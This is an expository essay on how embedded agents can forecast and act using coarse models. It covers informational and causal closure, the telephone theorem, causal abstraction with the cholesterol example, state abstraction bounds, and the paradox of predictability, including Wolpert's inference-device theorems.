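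Small measurement errors can also make the repair fail. If an agent measures a pendulum's position to within a millimetre and takes two readings a hundredth of a second apart, its estimate of the speed could be wrong by 20 centimetres per second. Taking the readings further apart reduces this error.

Nonlinear systems generally have no exact law that uses a finite number of past readings. For these systems, Liu and Xiu introduce a condition they call diminishing ambiguity. It requires that if two possible histories look the same to the agent for a time T, the present rates of change of the observed quantity differ by at most Ce^(−αT), where C and α are positive constants. The agent can then estimate the present rate of change from a record of length T with an error no larger than this bound, and lengthening the record by (ln 10)/α cuts the bound to a tenth.

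If the observed quantity changes smoothly, the condition holds automatically, because an exact record of even the last second determines the present slope. But the slope alone doesn't provide a long-range forecast. The condition is more restrictive for quantities whose rate can change abruptly, such as the temperature of the hottest room in a building. When a second room overtakes the hottest one, the maximum may suddenly begin to rise, and its past record may not show that this is about to happen. Liu and Xiu leave open how to check whether a particular system meets their condition.

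Sometimes even a complete record of past coarse states doesn't determine the next one. This happens in the fish pond, with its rule 4r(1 − r), if we record only whether the density is below or above half the pond's capacity. Densities from 0 to 0.5 lead to every possible density the following week, and so do densities from 0.5 to 1. A record of "below" and "above", however long, therefore never rules out either result for the next week. In the long run the records look just like tosses of a fair coin, even though the pond is deterministic.

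### Closed laws that involve chance

The condition π(f(x)) = F(π(x)) holds only if the current coarse state determines the next one with certainty. An agent may be content with probabilities, as long as knowing the microstate would not improve them. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) calls this property informational closure and defines it using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A coarse process is informationally closed if its own past contains as much information about its future as the full microscopic past does.

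This definition allows for memory because it compares whole histories. It also distinguishes cases that look alike to an agent who sees only the coarse variable.

| What the agent records | Does the present value fix the next? | Does the whole record fix the next? | Would microscopic data improve on the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state cycle, odd or even | Yes | Yes | No |
| Four-state cycle, low or high | No | Yes | No |
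| Fish pond, below or above half | No | No | Yes |
| Pure noise | No | No | No |

The last two rows would look identical in the agent's notebook, although a finer measurement would help the agent predict the pond but not the noise. Rosas and colleagues use noise to show that informational closure is not enough to make a coarse description interesting. If one part of a system is independent random noise, that part is informationally closed because nothing helps to predict it.

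Rosas and colleagues' main comparison is with software. When a program computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on what individual electrons are doing. They call a process causally closed if every microscopic difference that affects its future also shows up in its own history, and they prove that this is equivalent to informational closure. The review *Emergence* (2025) explains causal closure as being able to control a system at the large scale without knowing its small-scale state, as a programmer does by changing code. But Rosas and colleagues say their definition guarantees the effects of interventions only if the microscopic description leaves nothing out. Whether a coarse model correctly predicts the effects of an agent's own actions is a further question.

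They also define a weaker property, computational closure. Each process, coarse or microscopic, has a simplest model that predicts it as well as its own history allows. Computational closure requires only that the coarse process's model be a coarsened version of the microscopic process's model. The fish pond passes this test if the agent records only "below" and "above", because the simplest model of those records is a fair coin, which has a single state, and any model can be coarsened to a single state. An agent therefore can't infer from computational closure that it can stop looking for finer data.

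Some computationally closed descriptions also depend on how the system starts. They work during the system's usual long-run behaviour but fail after something disturbs it. According to Rosas and colleagues, informational closure is more robust because it depends on the system's transition probabilities, not on where it starts. The difference would matter most to an agent in an emergency, when the system no longer behaves as usual.

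### Information that lasts

Another approach is to identify which facts about the present remain useful far into the future. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) compares a physical system to the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. Each player knows only what the previous one whispered, so information about the original message can be lost but never regained.

The mutual information between the original message M₀ and the nth message Mₙ can't increase with n or fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each further step loses almost no information. Wentworth proves that a step preserves all the information about M₀ only if some feature of the message carries all of that information and is certain to stay the same through the step. That means there are functions g and h for which g(Mₙ) = h(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1. In the game, this feature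 might be the length of the message, if every player keeps it the same.

He applies this to an isolated box of gas. Molecular collisions amplify tiny uncertainties until the details of the original arrangement no longer help predict anything. The energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same, so they still carry information. This would explain why a few large-scale variables are enough for long-range forecasts of a gas.

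The feature may be preserved exactly only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then two pieces to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of standard deviation σ in every cut. No single string preserves the original length, but the average length changes less and less from one stage to the next, because the new errors are averaged over more strings. The variance of the average's total error is σ²/2 + σ²/4 + σ²/8 + …, which never exceeds σ², so someone who has only the latest strings can estimate the original length about as well as from a single direct copy.

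The theorem applies more narrowly to deterministic systems than the gas example suggests. In the four-state cycle, the present microstate always determines the original one, so no information is lost and the theorem gives no reason to prefer a coarse variable. The same is true of an isolated classical gas, whose exact microstate determines its past. Wentworth relies on quantum uncertainty for the noise that causes information to be lost. An agent's imprecise measurements could also supply noise, but then which information lasts depends partly on the agent.

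We also can't learn much from a long-run limit about which information is useful for forecasts with a deadline. An unusually warm ocean will eventually cool, and its warmth this month will then reveal almost nothing about the weather, but that warmth is still useful for forecasting next season. When someone opens the valve between the two flasks, the information about which one started at the higher pressure soon disappears, but an agent needs it to predict which way the gas will flow.

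In a comment published with the theorem, a reader argues that the mathematics is close to a tautology, since it states that an agent should keep whatever is relevant to M₀ and that losses must eventually level off. The reader also points out that the theorem gives no method for finding lasting quantities in a general system. Both criticisms seem fair. The theorem is more useful for describing what long-lived coarse variables have in common than for finding them.

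### Starting from the forecast the agent wants

An agent can also start with the quantity it wants to forecast and work out what it can ignore. Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, does this by fixing an observable and a number of steps, H. Two microstates belong to the same macrostate if they give the same sequence of values of the observable from now until H steps later. This is the coarsest description sufficient for the task, because any description that merged two microstates with different sequences would give a wrong forecast for at least one of them.

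The number of states an agent must distinguish depends on what it wants to forecast as well as on the system. In the four-state cycle, it needs only two macrostates to forecast whether the state will be odd or even, whatever the value of H. To forecast low or high even one step ahead, it needs all four microstates: state 1 gives low then low, state 2 gives low then high, state 3 gives high then high, and state 4 gives high then low.

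Applying this definition directly would often defeat its purpose. The agent would have to work out the sequence for every microstate to find which ones give the same sequence, and that takes more work than a single forecast. The definition specifies the ideal coarse description, but an agent would usually have to approach it through experience or by finding some regularity in the laws.

The variables needed for a task may also change over time. Palessandro describes a system with a visible digit, an endless list of hidden digits that never change, and a mechanism that replaces the visible digit with a copy of one hidden digit at a time. If the mechanism is about to select the second, fifth and second hidden digits, an agent forecasting the next three visible values needs to know only the second and fifth hidden digits. A few steps later, it may need different ones.

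If the mechanism goes through the list in order, the agent can predict when each hidden digit will matter. Palessandro then replaces it with a mechanism that runs every program side by side, each with its own number as input, and selects the nth hidden digit when the nth program halts. The nth digit therefore matters only if the nth program halts. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can decide for every digit whether it will ever matter, even though the agent knows the laws and has a complete list of the candidates.

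The result requires an infinite system. A finite deterministic system must eventually repeat itself, so an agent with enough time could follow it until it repeated and list every variable that had mattered. A deadline also removes the difficulty, as it did for questions about rule 110. But a deadline doesn't help an agent that wants to discard a variable permanently, because the agent needs to know that the variable will never matter.

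## How does an agent use a coarse model to choose an action?

To choose an action, an agent forecasts, for each action open to it, what would happen if it took that action, and then compares the results. It needs these conditional forecasts because what will happen depends partly on its decision.

### Heating a room

Suppose a room is at 16°C and the air outside is at 6°C. Each hour the room loses a tenth of the difference, and a heater adds 3°C an hour when it is on. If the temperature is T now, then an hour later it is

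T − 0.1(T − 6) + 3h,

where h is 1 if the heater is on and 0 if it is off. The room will therefore reach 16 − 1 + 3 = 18°C with the heater on and 16 − 1 = 15°C with it off. An agent that wants the room at 18°C should turn the heater on. It needs two thermometer readings and the two rates, but no data about air molecules.

The agent can check only one of these forecasts. If it turns the heater on, it never finds out whether the room would have been at 15°C otherwise. It still needs that forecast to know that the heater is worth running.

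The same rule works for longer plans. Suppose the agent wants the room to be at 18°C or more in three hours, with as little heating as possible. It can have the heater on or off in each hour, which gives eight plans. With no heating, the room will be at about 13.3°C. An hour of heating raises the final temperature by 2.4°C if it comes first, 2.7°C if it comes second and 3°C if it comes last. The agent therefore needs at least two hours of heating, and any two will do. There are about 17 million such plans for a whole day, and a computer could check them all in a few seconds.

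### When the agent's own action breaks the law

Calculations like these are reliable only if the coarse model meets an extra condition. A closed macro-law has to hold when the agent leaves the system alone. For choosing actions, the law also has to hold under everything the agent might do. If f(x, a) is the microstate that follows microstate x when the agent takes action a, there must be a rule F such that

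π(f(x, a)) = F(π(x), a) for every microstate x and every action a.

In words, each action must have the same coarse effect whichever of the macrostate's microstates is present.

A coarse description can perfectly predict a system that the agent only watches, yet fail to predict what the agent's actions will do. In the four-state cycle, odd and even states alternate forever if nobody interferes. Suppose the agent has a button that moves the system two states ahead if it is in state 1, and one state ahead otherwise. If the agent presses the button when the state is odd, the next state is odd if the system was in state 1 and even if it was in state 3. An agent that had recorded only odd and even couldn't tell which would happen, even if all its earlier predictions had been correct.

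### One action that is really two

The action itself can also be too coarse. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use the example of total cholesterol, which they treat as a combination of LDL and HDL. In their example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. The population shares follow from their assumption that 20 per cent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 per cent have high LDL. They made up the following risks.

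| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Suppose a doctor knows only that a patient has medium total cholesterol. Most such people have high LDL, so the best forecast of the patient's risk is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8)/0.44, or about 61 per cent. The forecast is good as long as the doctor does nothing.

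The doctor can't use the figure of 61 per cent to predict what will happen if she brings a patient's total cholesterol to medium. She could reach medium by making HDL high and LDL low, which gives a risk of 10 per cent, or by making HDL low and LDL high, which gives a risk of 80 per cent. The average risk in the population is 48 per cent, so "bring cholesterol to medium" describes both a treatment that helps and one that harms. Spirtes and Scheines call such an action an ambiguous manipulation.

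Without more information, the doctor could give the range of possible effects, put probabilities on the different ways of reaching the target, or admit that she can't tell. Spirtes and Scheines warn against giving just one of the possible effects. A randomised trial would lead to this mistake if every treated patient took a drug that raised HDL and lowered LDL. The measured risk at medium cholesterol would be 10 per cent, but the results would not show that another drug could reach the same level with the opposite effect.

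According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), something like this happened in real research. Experimenters put patients on diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol. Some found that higher cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others found the opposite.

An ambiguous action does no harm if its different versions have the same effect on what the agent cares about. In a second version of the example, Spirtes and Scheines set the risk of heart disease at 30 per cent for everyone with medium cholesterol. The doctor can then ignore the difference between HDL and LDL if heart disease is all she cares about. But the example also includes another illness, which affects 20 per cent of people with low HDL and 90 per cent of those with high HDL. If she wants to prevent that illness too, total cholesterol is again too coarse.

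### Matching coarse actions to fine ones

Rubenstein and colleagues give a general test for whether a coarse model is safe to act on. They work with structural equation models, in which an equation gives the value of each variable in terms of other variables and random noise. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value.

Their test uses two mappings. One, τ, assigns a coarse state to each fine state, and the other, ω, assigns a coarse action to each fine action. If P_i is the probability distribution over fine states after the fine action i, and Q_j is the coarse model's distribution after the coarse action j, then the test is

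τ(P_i) = Q_ω(i) for every allowed fine action i.

The agent must get the same probabilities whether it works out an action's effects in full detail and then coarsens them, or coarsens the action and uses the coarse model. Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse model that meets this requirement an exact transformation of the fine one. With such a model of a gas, an agent can work out how heating the gas changes its pressure without calculating how heating changes the motion of each molecule.

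They also require every coarse action to correspond to at least one fine action, so that the agent has a way to carry it out. If the agent can add one fine action to another without undoing the first, it must be able to do the same with their coarse versions. Otherwise a plan with several steps could look impossible in the coarse model when it is possible in the world.

Total cholesterol fails the test because both ways of reaching a medium level correspond to the same coarse action but lead to different risks. Keeping HDL and LDL as separate variables would fix this, and so would restricting the allowed actions. If the only available treatment raises HDL and lowers LDL, the doctor can correctly forecast a risk of 10 per cent for treated patients with medium cholesterol, but she would still need the 61 per cent figure for untreated patients with the same level.

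Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that averages pass the test in some linear systems. Suppose a building has four rooms and several heaters, each of which warms some rooms more than others. If an extra kilowatt from any heater raises the four room temperatures by a total of 2°C, it raises the average by 0.5°C, and an agent that cares about the average needs to know only the total power. But if one heater stands by an open window and raises the total by only 1°C per kilowatt, "add a kilowatt" is ambiguous, because it could raise the average by 0.5°C or 0.25°C depending on the heater.

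Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that the test is too easy to pass, because it can allow so few actions that it barely constrains the coarse model. One of their examples has two variables, which we can think of as a dial and a heater. In the first model, the dial controls the heater, and the only allowed action is to turn the dial. In the second, the dial has no effect on the heater, and the only allowed action sets both to the same position. The dial and heater match after every allowed action in either model, so each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, even though turning the dial alone would warm the room only in the first.

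Beckers and Halpern therefore require the coarse-graining to determine which coarse action, if any, corresponds to each fine one. Suppose 99 voters belong to three groups of 33, and a coarse model records only the number of yes votes in each group. If a campaigner fixes all 33 votes in a group, that determines the group's total, so the action has a coarse counterpart. Fixing one person's vote doesn't determine the total, so that action has no coarse counterpart, and the campaigner can't use the coarse model to forecast its effect.

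Some sensible coarse models work only for certain actions. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity, height and mass, and coarsen these to its kinetic and potential energy. If we know only that someone has set the mass to 2 kilograms, the object could have any combination of the two energies, so their definition matches this action with doing nothing in the coarse model. But doubling an object's mass while keeping its velocity and height the same doubles both energies. The coarse model becomes usable if it allows only actions that set all three quantities.

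Beckers and Halpern concede that there is no problem with the dial and heater if we consider only the allowed actions. An agent that will never have other actions could reasonably accept the easier test. But most agents acquire new tools, and an agent that gets a new drug or heater has to check again whether its coarse model covers it.

### Grouping states by what the agent wants

The formal conditions so far do not include the agent's goals. Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of repeated choice, represent those goals with rewards. At each step, the agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state u with probability P(u | s, a). Researchers use this model to study state abstraction, or how an agent can plan with fewer states.

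An agent can put two states s and s′ in the same group without losing anything if, for every action a and every group C,

r(s, a) = r(s′, a) and Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | s′, a),

where each sum runs over the states u in C. Every action must give the same immediate reward from both states and the same chance of moving to each group. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) calls a grouping with this property a bisimulation and traces it to earlier work on Markov chains, which have no actions or rewards.

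*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes. A suitable grouping includes where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but leaves out the wallpaper.

The reward condition also lets an agent use the trivial grouping, which puts every state together, only if each action's reward is the same in every state. The agent then loses nothing by using it, because the same action is best everywhere.

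Exact matches are rare, so an agent usually has to group states that are only similar. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove limits on how much reward the agent can lose by doing this. They assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a discount factor less than 1. The value of a way of acting is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from it.

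Suppose the agent groups two states only if, for every action, the value of taking that action and then acting optimally differs by at most ε between them. It builds a coarse model by averaging the rewards and transition probabilities within each group, finds the best way to act in that model, and acts that way in the real problem. Abel and colleagues prove that, from any starting state, the agent loses at most

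2ε/(1 − γ)²

compared with acting optimally.

If γ = 0.9, the greatest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 2, or a fifth of that maximum. If γ = 0.99, the greatest possible value is 100, but the bound on the loss with the same ε is 200, which guarantees nothing. An agent that cares more about the distant future therefore has to group states with a much smaller ε to get the same guarantee.

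To use this bound, the agent must know which states have similar values under optimal action, and it may have to solve the full problem first to find out. Abel and colleagues make this criticism of exact abstractions and argue that approximate ones can rely on knowledge that is easier to get. Their bound for grouping states with similar rewards and transition probabilities fits that argument better, because the agent can compare these without knowing the best way to act. But that bound is 2ε(1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where N is the number of states in the full problem. With γ = 0.9 and a thousand states, it guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.000006. Both bounds describe the worst case, and the actual loss may be far smaller, but they give little assurance to an agent that can't already solve the problem.

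### A map smaller than the world

A Markov decision process treats the agent's action as an input from outside, like the buttons Alexei presses on his video game controller. But an embedded agent's decision is an event in the world it is modelling. Wentworth, who proved the telephone theorem, argues in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* that the problems this causes are mostly problems of abstraction.

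Like Demski and Garrabrant, he starts from the fact that an agent's map must be smaller than the territory it represents. A good map still gives reliable answers to some questions. A street map of New York leaves out potholes, water mains and street widths, but a walker can use it to work out the distance from Times Square to the Metropolitan Museum. Someone planning to dig up the road needs a map of the water mains as well.

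To choose an action, the agent must be able to ask what would happen if it did something it may not do. Wentworth's example is an agent that wonders what would happen if it dropped an apple on a table, even though it can see from its own program that it won't. The model must therefore represent causes, and changes made in the model must correspond to changes in the world. The agent must also be able to tell which part of the model represents itself, because otherwise it won't know which of those changes it can bring about.

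The second requirement is close to the one that Rubenstein and colleagues state formally. The third is new, and it matters for an embedded agent. In the heating example, the agent has to know that it controls h but not the outdoor temperature.

Wentworth says he wants to illustrate an intuition rather than prove a result. He expects a good theory of maps that don't contain themselves to lead naturally to one for maps that do. A commenter on the post questions this order, arguing that a map's effects on the territory are part of what makes it useful, and that studying them from the start would rule out tempting but mistaken simplifications. The heating example can't show who is right, because the heater doesn't react to the agent's forecast.

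Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argues more generally in *Thou Art Physics* that a person's weighing of options is itself part of physics and one of the ways the future comes about. On his view, people's choices can help determine the future even if physics determines it, which people often imagine is impossible. He also argues that planning needs a lawful world, with "at least some patches of determinism", because nobody could bring about a chosen result amid chaos.

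Yudkowsky is right that planning needs order, but it doesn't need strict determinism. If the heater fails to start one time in ten, turning it on gives an expected temperature of 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 15 = 17.7°C, so the agent still has a good reason to turn it on. Yudkowsky weakens the claim when he says that the future must be determined by "some law, some order".

Determinism isn't enough either, since someone who adds a few fish to the pond today can't usefully forecast how that will change the density in eight weeks. The agent needs a regularity that connects actions it can take with results it can recognise, and that lasts at least as long as its plan.

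### Finding the right variables

An agent can apply these conditions only to variables it has already thought of. The heating example starts with temperature, but nobody told the first cholesterol researchers to measure HDL and LDL separately. Rubenstein and colleagues say they offer no criterion for choosing among a system's exact transformations. Wentworth says a theory of abstraction has to solve, among other problems, how to construct a map that discards as much as possible but can still be used to answer a given set of questions.

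Collecting more data on the wrong variables may not help. Spirtes and Scheines consider researchers who measure total cholesterol, heart disease, an illness caused by high HDL and another caused by high LDL. The two illnesses are unrelated to each other, but each is correlated with total cholesterol. Under standard methods of causal inference, this pattern is evidence that cholesterol does not cause either illness. Researchers who assume that "change total cholesterol" is a single action would therefore conclude that it has no effect on the HDL illness. But a treatment that raises total cholesterol by raising HDL increases the risk of that illness from 20 to 90 per cent. If the researchers allow for ambiguous actions, they should conclude that they can't tell whether changing total cholesterol affects the illness.

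*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that there may be no adequate causal model containing only total cholesterol and heart disease. The two are correlated, so any model that fits the data must have one causing the other, but neither direction correctly predicts the effects of the interventions the paper considers. Researchers would need to use different variables.

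The Causal Faithfulness Assumption, which is common in causal inference, also makes good coarse variables harder to recognise. As Spirtes describes it in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, the assumption holds that variables are independent only where the causal structure makes them so. In the version of the cholesterol example where everyone with medium total cholesterol has a 30 per cent risk of heart disease, learning someone's HDL adds nothing to the forecast once we know their total. This independence makes total cholesterol a good variable for forecasting heart disease, but the assumption rules it out because it arises from two numbers that happen to be equal. Spirtes and Scheines modify the assumption to allow such cases.

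Some agents inherit suitable variables. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Wentworth describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. It tracks whether the sugar concentration around it is rising or falling. The bacterium keeps swimming if the concentration is rising, and stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction if it is falling. This is enough to bring the bacteria in a tray to a sugar cube, though none of them has a record of where the sugar molecules are. Natural selection produced this behavior over many generations, so no single bacterium had to discover which variable to track. Similarly, people learn about temperature from other people and buy thermometers that somebody else designed.

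An agent without such help can still experiment, and it will get more reliable results if it defines its actions by what it does rather than by what it hopes to achieve. A trial of a drug can show how it affects patients like those in the trial, even if nobody yet knows about HDL and LDL. But a different drug may have a different effect on those patients, even if it produces the same total cholesterol.

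## What happens when a forecast changes the thing it forecasts?

An agent that forecasts the temperature of a heated room can announce its forecast without changing the temperature. A traffic forecast can change the traffic, because drivers who hear that a road will be clear may fill it. In the extreme case, a system that receives a forecast of its behaviour always does something else. Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the paradox of predictability.

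### A box with two lights

Ismael describes a box that flashes red if someone feeds it the forecast that it will flash green, and flashes green if the forecast is red. The box is a counterpredictive device, a system built to do the opposite of any prediction of its behaviour that it receives. An engineer can wire any machine with two possible inputs and two possible outputs to behave this way, and it will work under ordinary deterministic laws.

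Suppose a predictor knows the complete state of the universe and all its laws, and can calculate as fast as it likes. At one o'clock it must print a forecast, P, of the colour A that the box will flash at two o'clock. Write 0 for red and 1 for green. Rummens and Cuypers set out the problem in these steps:

1. The predictor succeeds only if P = A.
2. The box receives P before it flashes.
3. If the box receives P, then A = not-P.
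4. The predictor therefore succeeds only if P = not-P.

Neither digit satisfies the last equation. If the predictor prints 0 the box flashes green, and if it prints 1 the box flashes red.

The universe is still deterministic, so the laws fix what the predictor does at one o'clock. Suppose its program makes it print 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. It then prints 0, and the box flashes green. Anyone who knows about this default, including the predictor, can work out the whole sequence in advance. But the predictor still can't print a correct answer, because printing 1 would make the box flash red.

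An external observer can correctly forecast green because the forecast never reaches the box. Nobody could wire the box to oppose that forecast, because the forecast equals the box's own action, A. The box would have to work out its own action and then do the opposite, which would require A = not-A.

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst points out that this is not strictly a paradox. Three things cannot all happen on the same occasion: the predictor is right, the box receives the prediction, and the box works properly. Any two of them can happen together. The puzzle is why an intelligence like Laplace's should fail at such a simple task.

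### Popper, Scriven and the question of speed

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor can't fully foresee its own future, even in classical physics. In one argument, he used Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical proof to suggest that a predictor can't tell in advance whether it will be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a predictor that answers every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

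Michael Scriven brought counterpredictive behaviour into the debate in his 1965 paper *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. In his version, nobody reveals the forecast. The person whose choice is being predicted has the same information and ability as the predictor, works out the forecast, and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false forecast or none.

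Rummens and Cuypers argue that this confuses what the information implies with what the predictor can deduce from it. In the case of the box, the information implies that the light will be green, but the predictor can't print "green" without making the light red. They also reject Scriven's claim that the unpredictability is specific to human behaviour, since a simple machine can be unpredictable in the same way. They don't think freedom requires unpredictability either. If someone predicts that a man will help his neighbour mend a shed, and the man sees no reason not to, he can help freely and the prediction can be right.

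In Scriven's version, each side has to calculate what the other will do, so the outcome may depend on who finishes first. David Lewis and Jane Richardson raised this point in a 1966 reply. Suppose the box takes three seconds to react to a new forecast. The predictor first sends "red", which sets the box to flash green. One second before two o'clock, the predictor sends "green". The box has no time to change, so it flashes green and the last forecast is correct.

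Rummens and Cuypers argue that a faster box would still defeat the predictor. If both the box and the predictor could calculate infinitely fast, the forecasts would alternate between red and green and never settle. If only the predictor were infinitely fast, it could succeed by waiting, but Rummens and Cuypers require it to give the forecast at a definite earlier time. Ismael also thinks speed is irrelevant, because the box acts on the forecast after receiving it, however long the predictor spent preparing it.

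Delaying a forecast can still be useful in practice. A pollster who publishes an exit poll only after voting has ended can't change the result, but nobody can use the poll to decide how to vote.

### Why does the predictor fail?

Rummens and Cuypers argue that the predictor fails because a prediction made inside the system is a physical event with its own effects. If the prediction P affects the action A that it predicts, then A = f(P) for some rule f. The predictor can then succeed only by announcing a forecast for which P = f(P), if one exists. A box with two lights can follow four such rules.

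| Rule | Flashes after "red" | Flashes after "green" | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | Red | Red | Red |
| Always green | Green | Green | Green |
| Obey the forecast | Red | Green | Red and green |
| Oppose the forecast | Green | Red | None |

Rummens and Cuypers call the obedient rule exceptional and say that situations of this kind will generally have no solution. This seems too pessimistic, since only one of the four rules has none. With ten possible outcomes instead of two, there are 10¹⁰ possible rules. In 9¹⁰ of them, or about 35 per cent, every forecast leads to one of the nine other outcomes, so no forecast can be correct. Real systems don't get their rules at random, so this figure isn't the probability of meeting such a system. But it shows that a forecast can influence the outcome and still have a good chance of being right.

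A forecast that changes what it forecasts is much harder to get right every time than once. In 1968, Alvin Goldman imagined a man who reads a complete and accurate book of his own life without making any of it false. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book could exist in some universe, but consider it a "quirky exception". The counting argument supports them. Suppose the book describes 100 independent occasions on which reading it affects what the man does, and each has a 65 per cent chance of having some description that would remain true after he read it. The chance that a true description exists for all 100 is about 2 in 10¹⁹.

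Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, later qualified the explanation. If a predictor works out that the box will flash green, it holds that result in its memory. The stored result is a physical event and is correct, but the predictor can't reveal it without making it false. A prediction therefore doesn't fail just because it is physical. Even if the predictor keeps the result secret, it may give the prediction away by acting on it.

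Ismael's explanation depends on the same difference between hidden and revealed forecasts. A revealed forecast interferes with the event it describes. If every way of calculating the event requires knowing the forecast, the predictor can't work out what will happen until it knows what it will forecast, and by then it has a reason to forecast something else.

She gives an even simpler example, in which someone asks a predictor whether the answer about to appear on its display is "no". Whether the display shows "yes" or "no", the answer is false. This resembles the liar paradox, the puzzle about the sentence "This sentence is false", except that the forecast undermines itself through a chain of causes that takes time, rather than through logic alone.

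Interference also varies in strength. Ismael says it is negligible for someone forecasting how lower temperatures will affect the tides in New Zealand. It matters a great deal in elections, where published forecasts influence who votes, and in stock markets, where people act on one another's predictions.

Dorst shows why imprecise measurement doesn't explain the failure. An engineer can build a box that flashes green whenever a lever is within a certain range. A predictor then needs to know only roughly where the lever is, so small errors don't matter. The same reply seems to apply to Ismael's argument that no embedded agent can know the total state of the universe. A bystander who sees the forecast go into the box can say which light will flash without knowing anything about distant stars.

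Dorst's own explanation relies on Humeanism, the view that laws of nature are patterns in the whole history of the universe and so depend partly on future events. He argues that an embedded predictor therefore can't know all the laws if it is going to meet a counterpredictive device. This may explain why no embedded agent can have all the knowledge of Laplace's intelligence, but it seems unnecessary for explaining the box, because even a predictor that knows exactly how the box works can't announce the right colour.

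Victor Gijsbers traced the paradox to Turing's halting problem, which has a similar structure. To show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt, Turing considered a program that receives a verdict about itself and does the opposite. But Rummens argues that undecidability can't be the root of the paradox, because in some clear examples of it everyone can work out what will happen. The box seems to be such an example when the predictor has a default answer. Rummens accepts that an example Gijsbers constructed does depend on undecidability, but considers its conditions too artificial for us to learn much from it about human interactions. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, adds that the halting problem is about whether something will ever happen, whereas the paradox concerns events at a known, finite time.

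Syrakos denies that the paradox shows anything about determinism or about whether deterministic systems are predictable. In his version, the predictor announces its forecast by pressing a red or green button, knowing that the green button lights the red bulb. Pressing the green button counts as predicting green only by convention. He concludes that the task is inconsistent because it requires the predictor to forecast a system while operating the system's controls in a way that makes the forecast false.

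In a published review, Dzhafarov disagrees. He imagines an all-knowing demon trying to predict whether it will move in an hour. The demon knows it can act against any prediction it makes, and Dzhafarov calls the result "predictive paralysis".

Syrakos is right that the box gives no reason to doubt determinism. But an agent inside the world often can't prevent its forecast from affecting the outcome. For example, a central bank that publishes an inflation forecast can't stop businesses from considering it when they set their prices. Even if the bank knows a great deal about how businesses behave, it may still need to work out whether any forecast it could publish would be correct.

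### Wolpert's theorems

Wolpert proved that no computer can predict everything, even with unlimited speed. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he applies the same reasoning more generally, to devices that observe, predict or remember. He calls them inference devices, and his definition does not depend on any particular laws of physics.

Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X(u) gives the way the device is set up in history u, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function Y(u) is its answer, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. Let Γ(u) be the quantity of interest, such as whether the sky is cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that in every history where X(u) = x,

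Y(u) = +1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 if not.

This means that, for each possible value, someone can set up the device so that its output always correctly indicates whether Γ has that value. Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) illustrates the definition with a forecast of the sky. The following version has only four possible histories.

| History | Question | Sky at noon | Answer |
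|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will it be cloudy? | Cloudy | Yes |
| 2 | Will it be cloudy? | Clear | No |
| 3 | Will it be clear? | Cloudy | No |
| 4 | Will it be clear? | Clear | Yes |

This device infers the state of the sky, because it gives the right answer to both questions in every history.

Wolpert's simplest theorem is that for every device there is some quantity it doesn't infer. To prove it, let Γ be the device's own answer, Y. To infer Γ, the device needs a setup for the question "Is Y equal to −1?" The correct answer is +1 (yes) when Y = −1, and −1 (no) when Y = +1. The setup would therefore have to guarantee that Y = −Y, which is impossible because Y is always either +1 or −1. So the device can't correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?"

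Wolpert also gives a version in which the question is about the state of the universe. Suppose a computer displays its answer at eleven o'clock. Take all the possible states of the universe at eleven in which the display shows "yes", use the laws to carry each state forward to noon, and call the resulting set H. Now ask the computer whether the universe will be outside H at noon. If it answers yes, the universe will be inside H, so the answer is wrong. If it answers no, the universe will be outside H and the answer is wrong again. (This last step assumes that the laws never carry two different states into the same one, which is true in classical mechanics when it is deterministic in both directions of time.)

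This result also applies to a team of predictors. Suppose each one can answer the questions the others get wrong, and an overseer chooses which of them answers each question. The overseer and the team together form a single inference device, so there is still a question they can't answer correctly.

Wolpert's second theorem is that two devices can't both infer each other if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. The two computers that try to predict each other's digits are an example.

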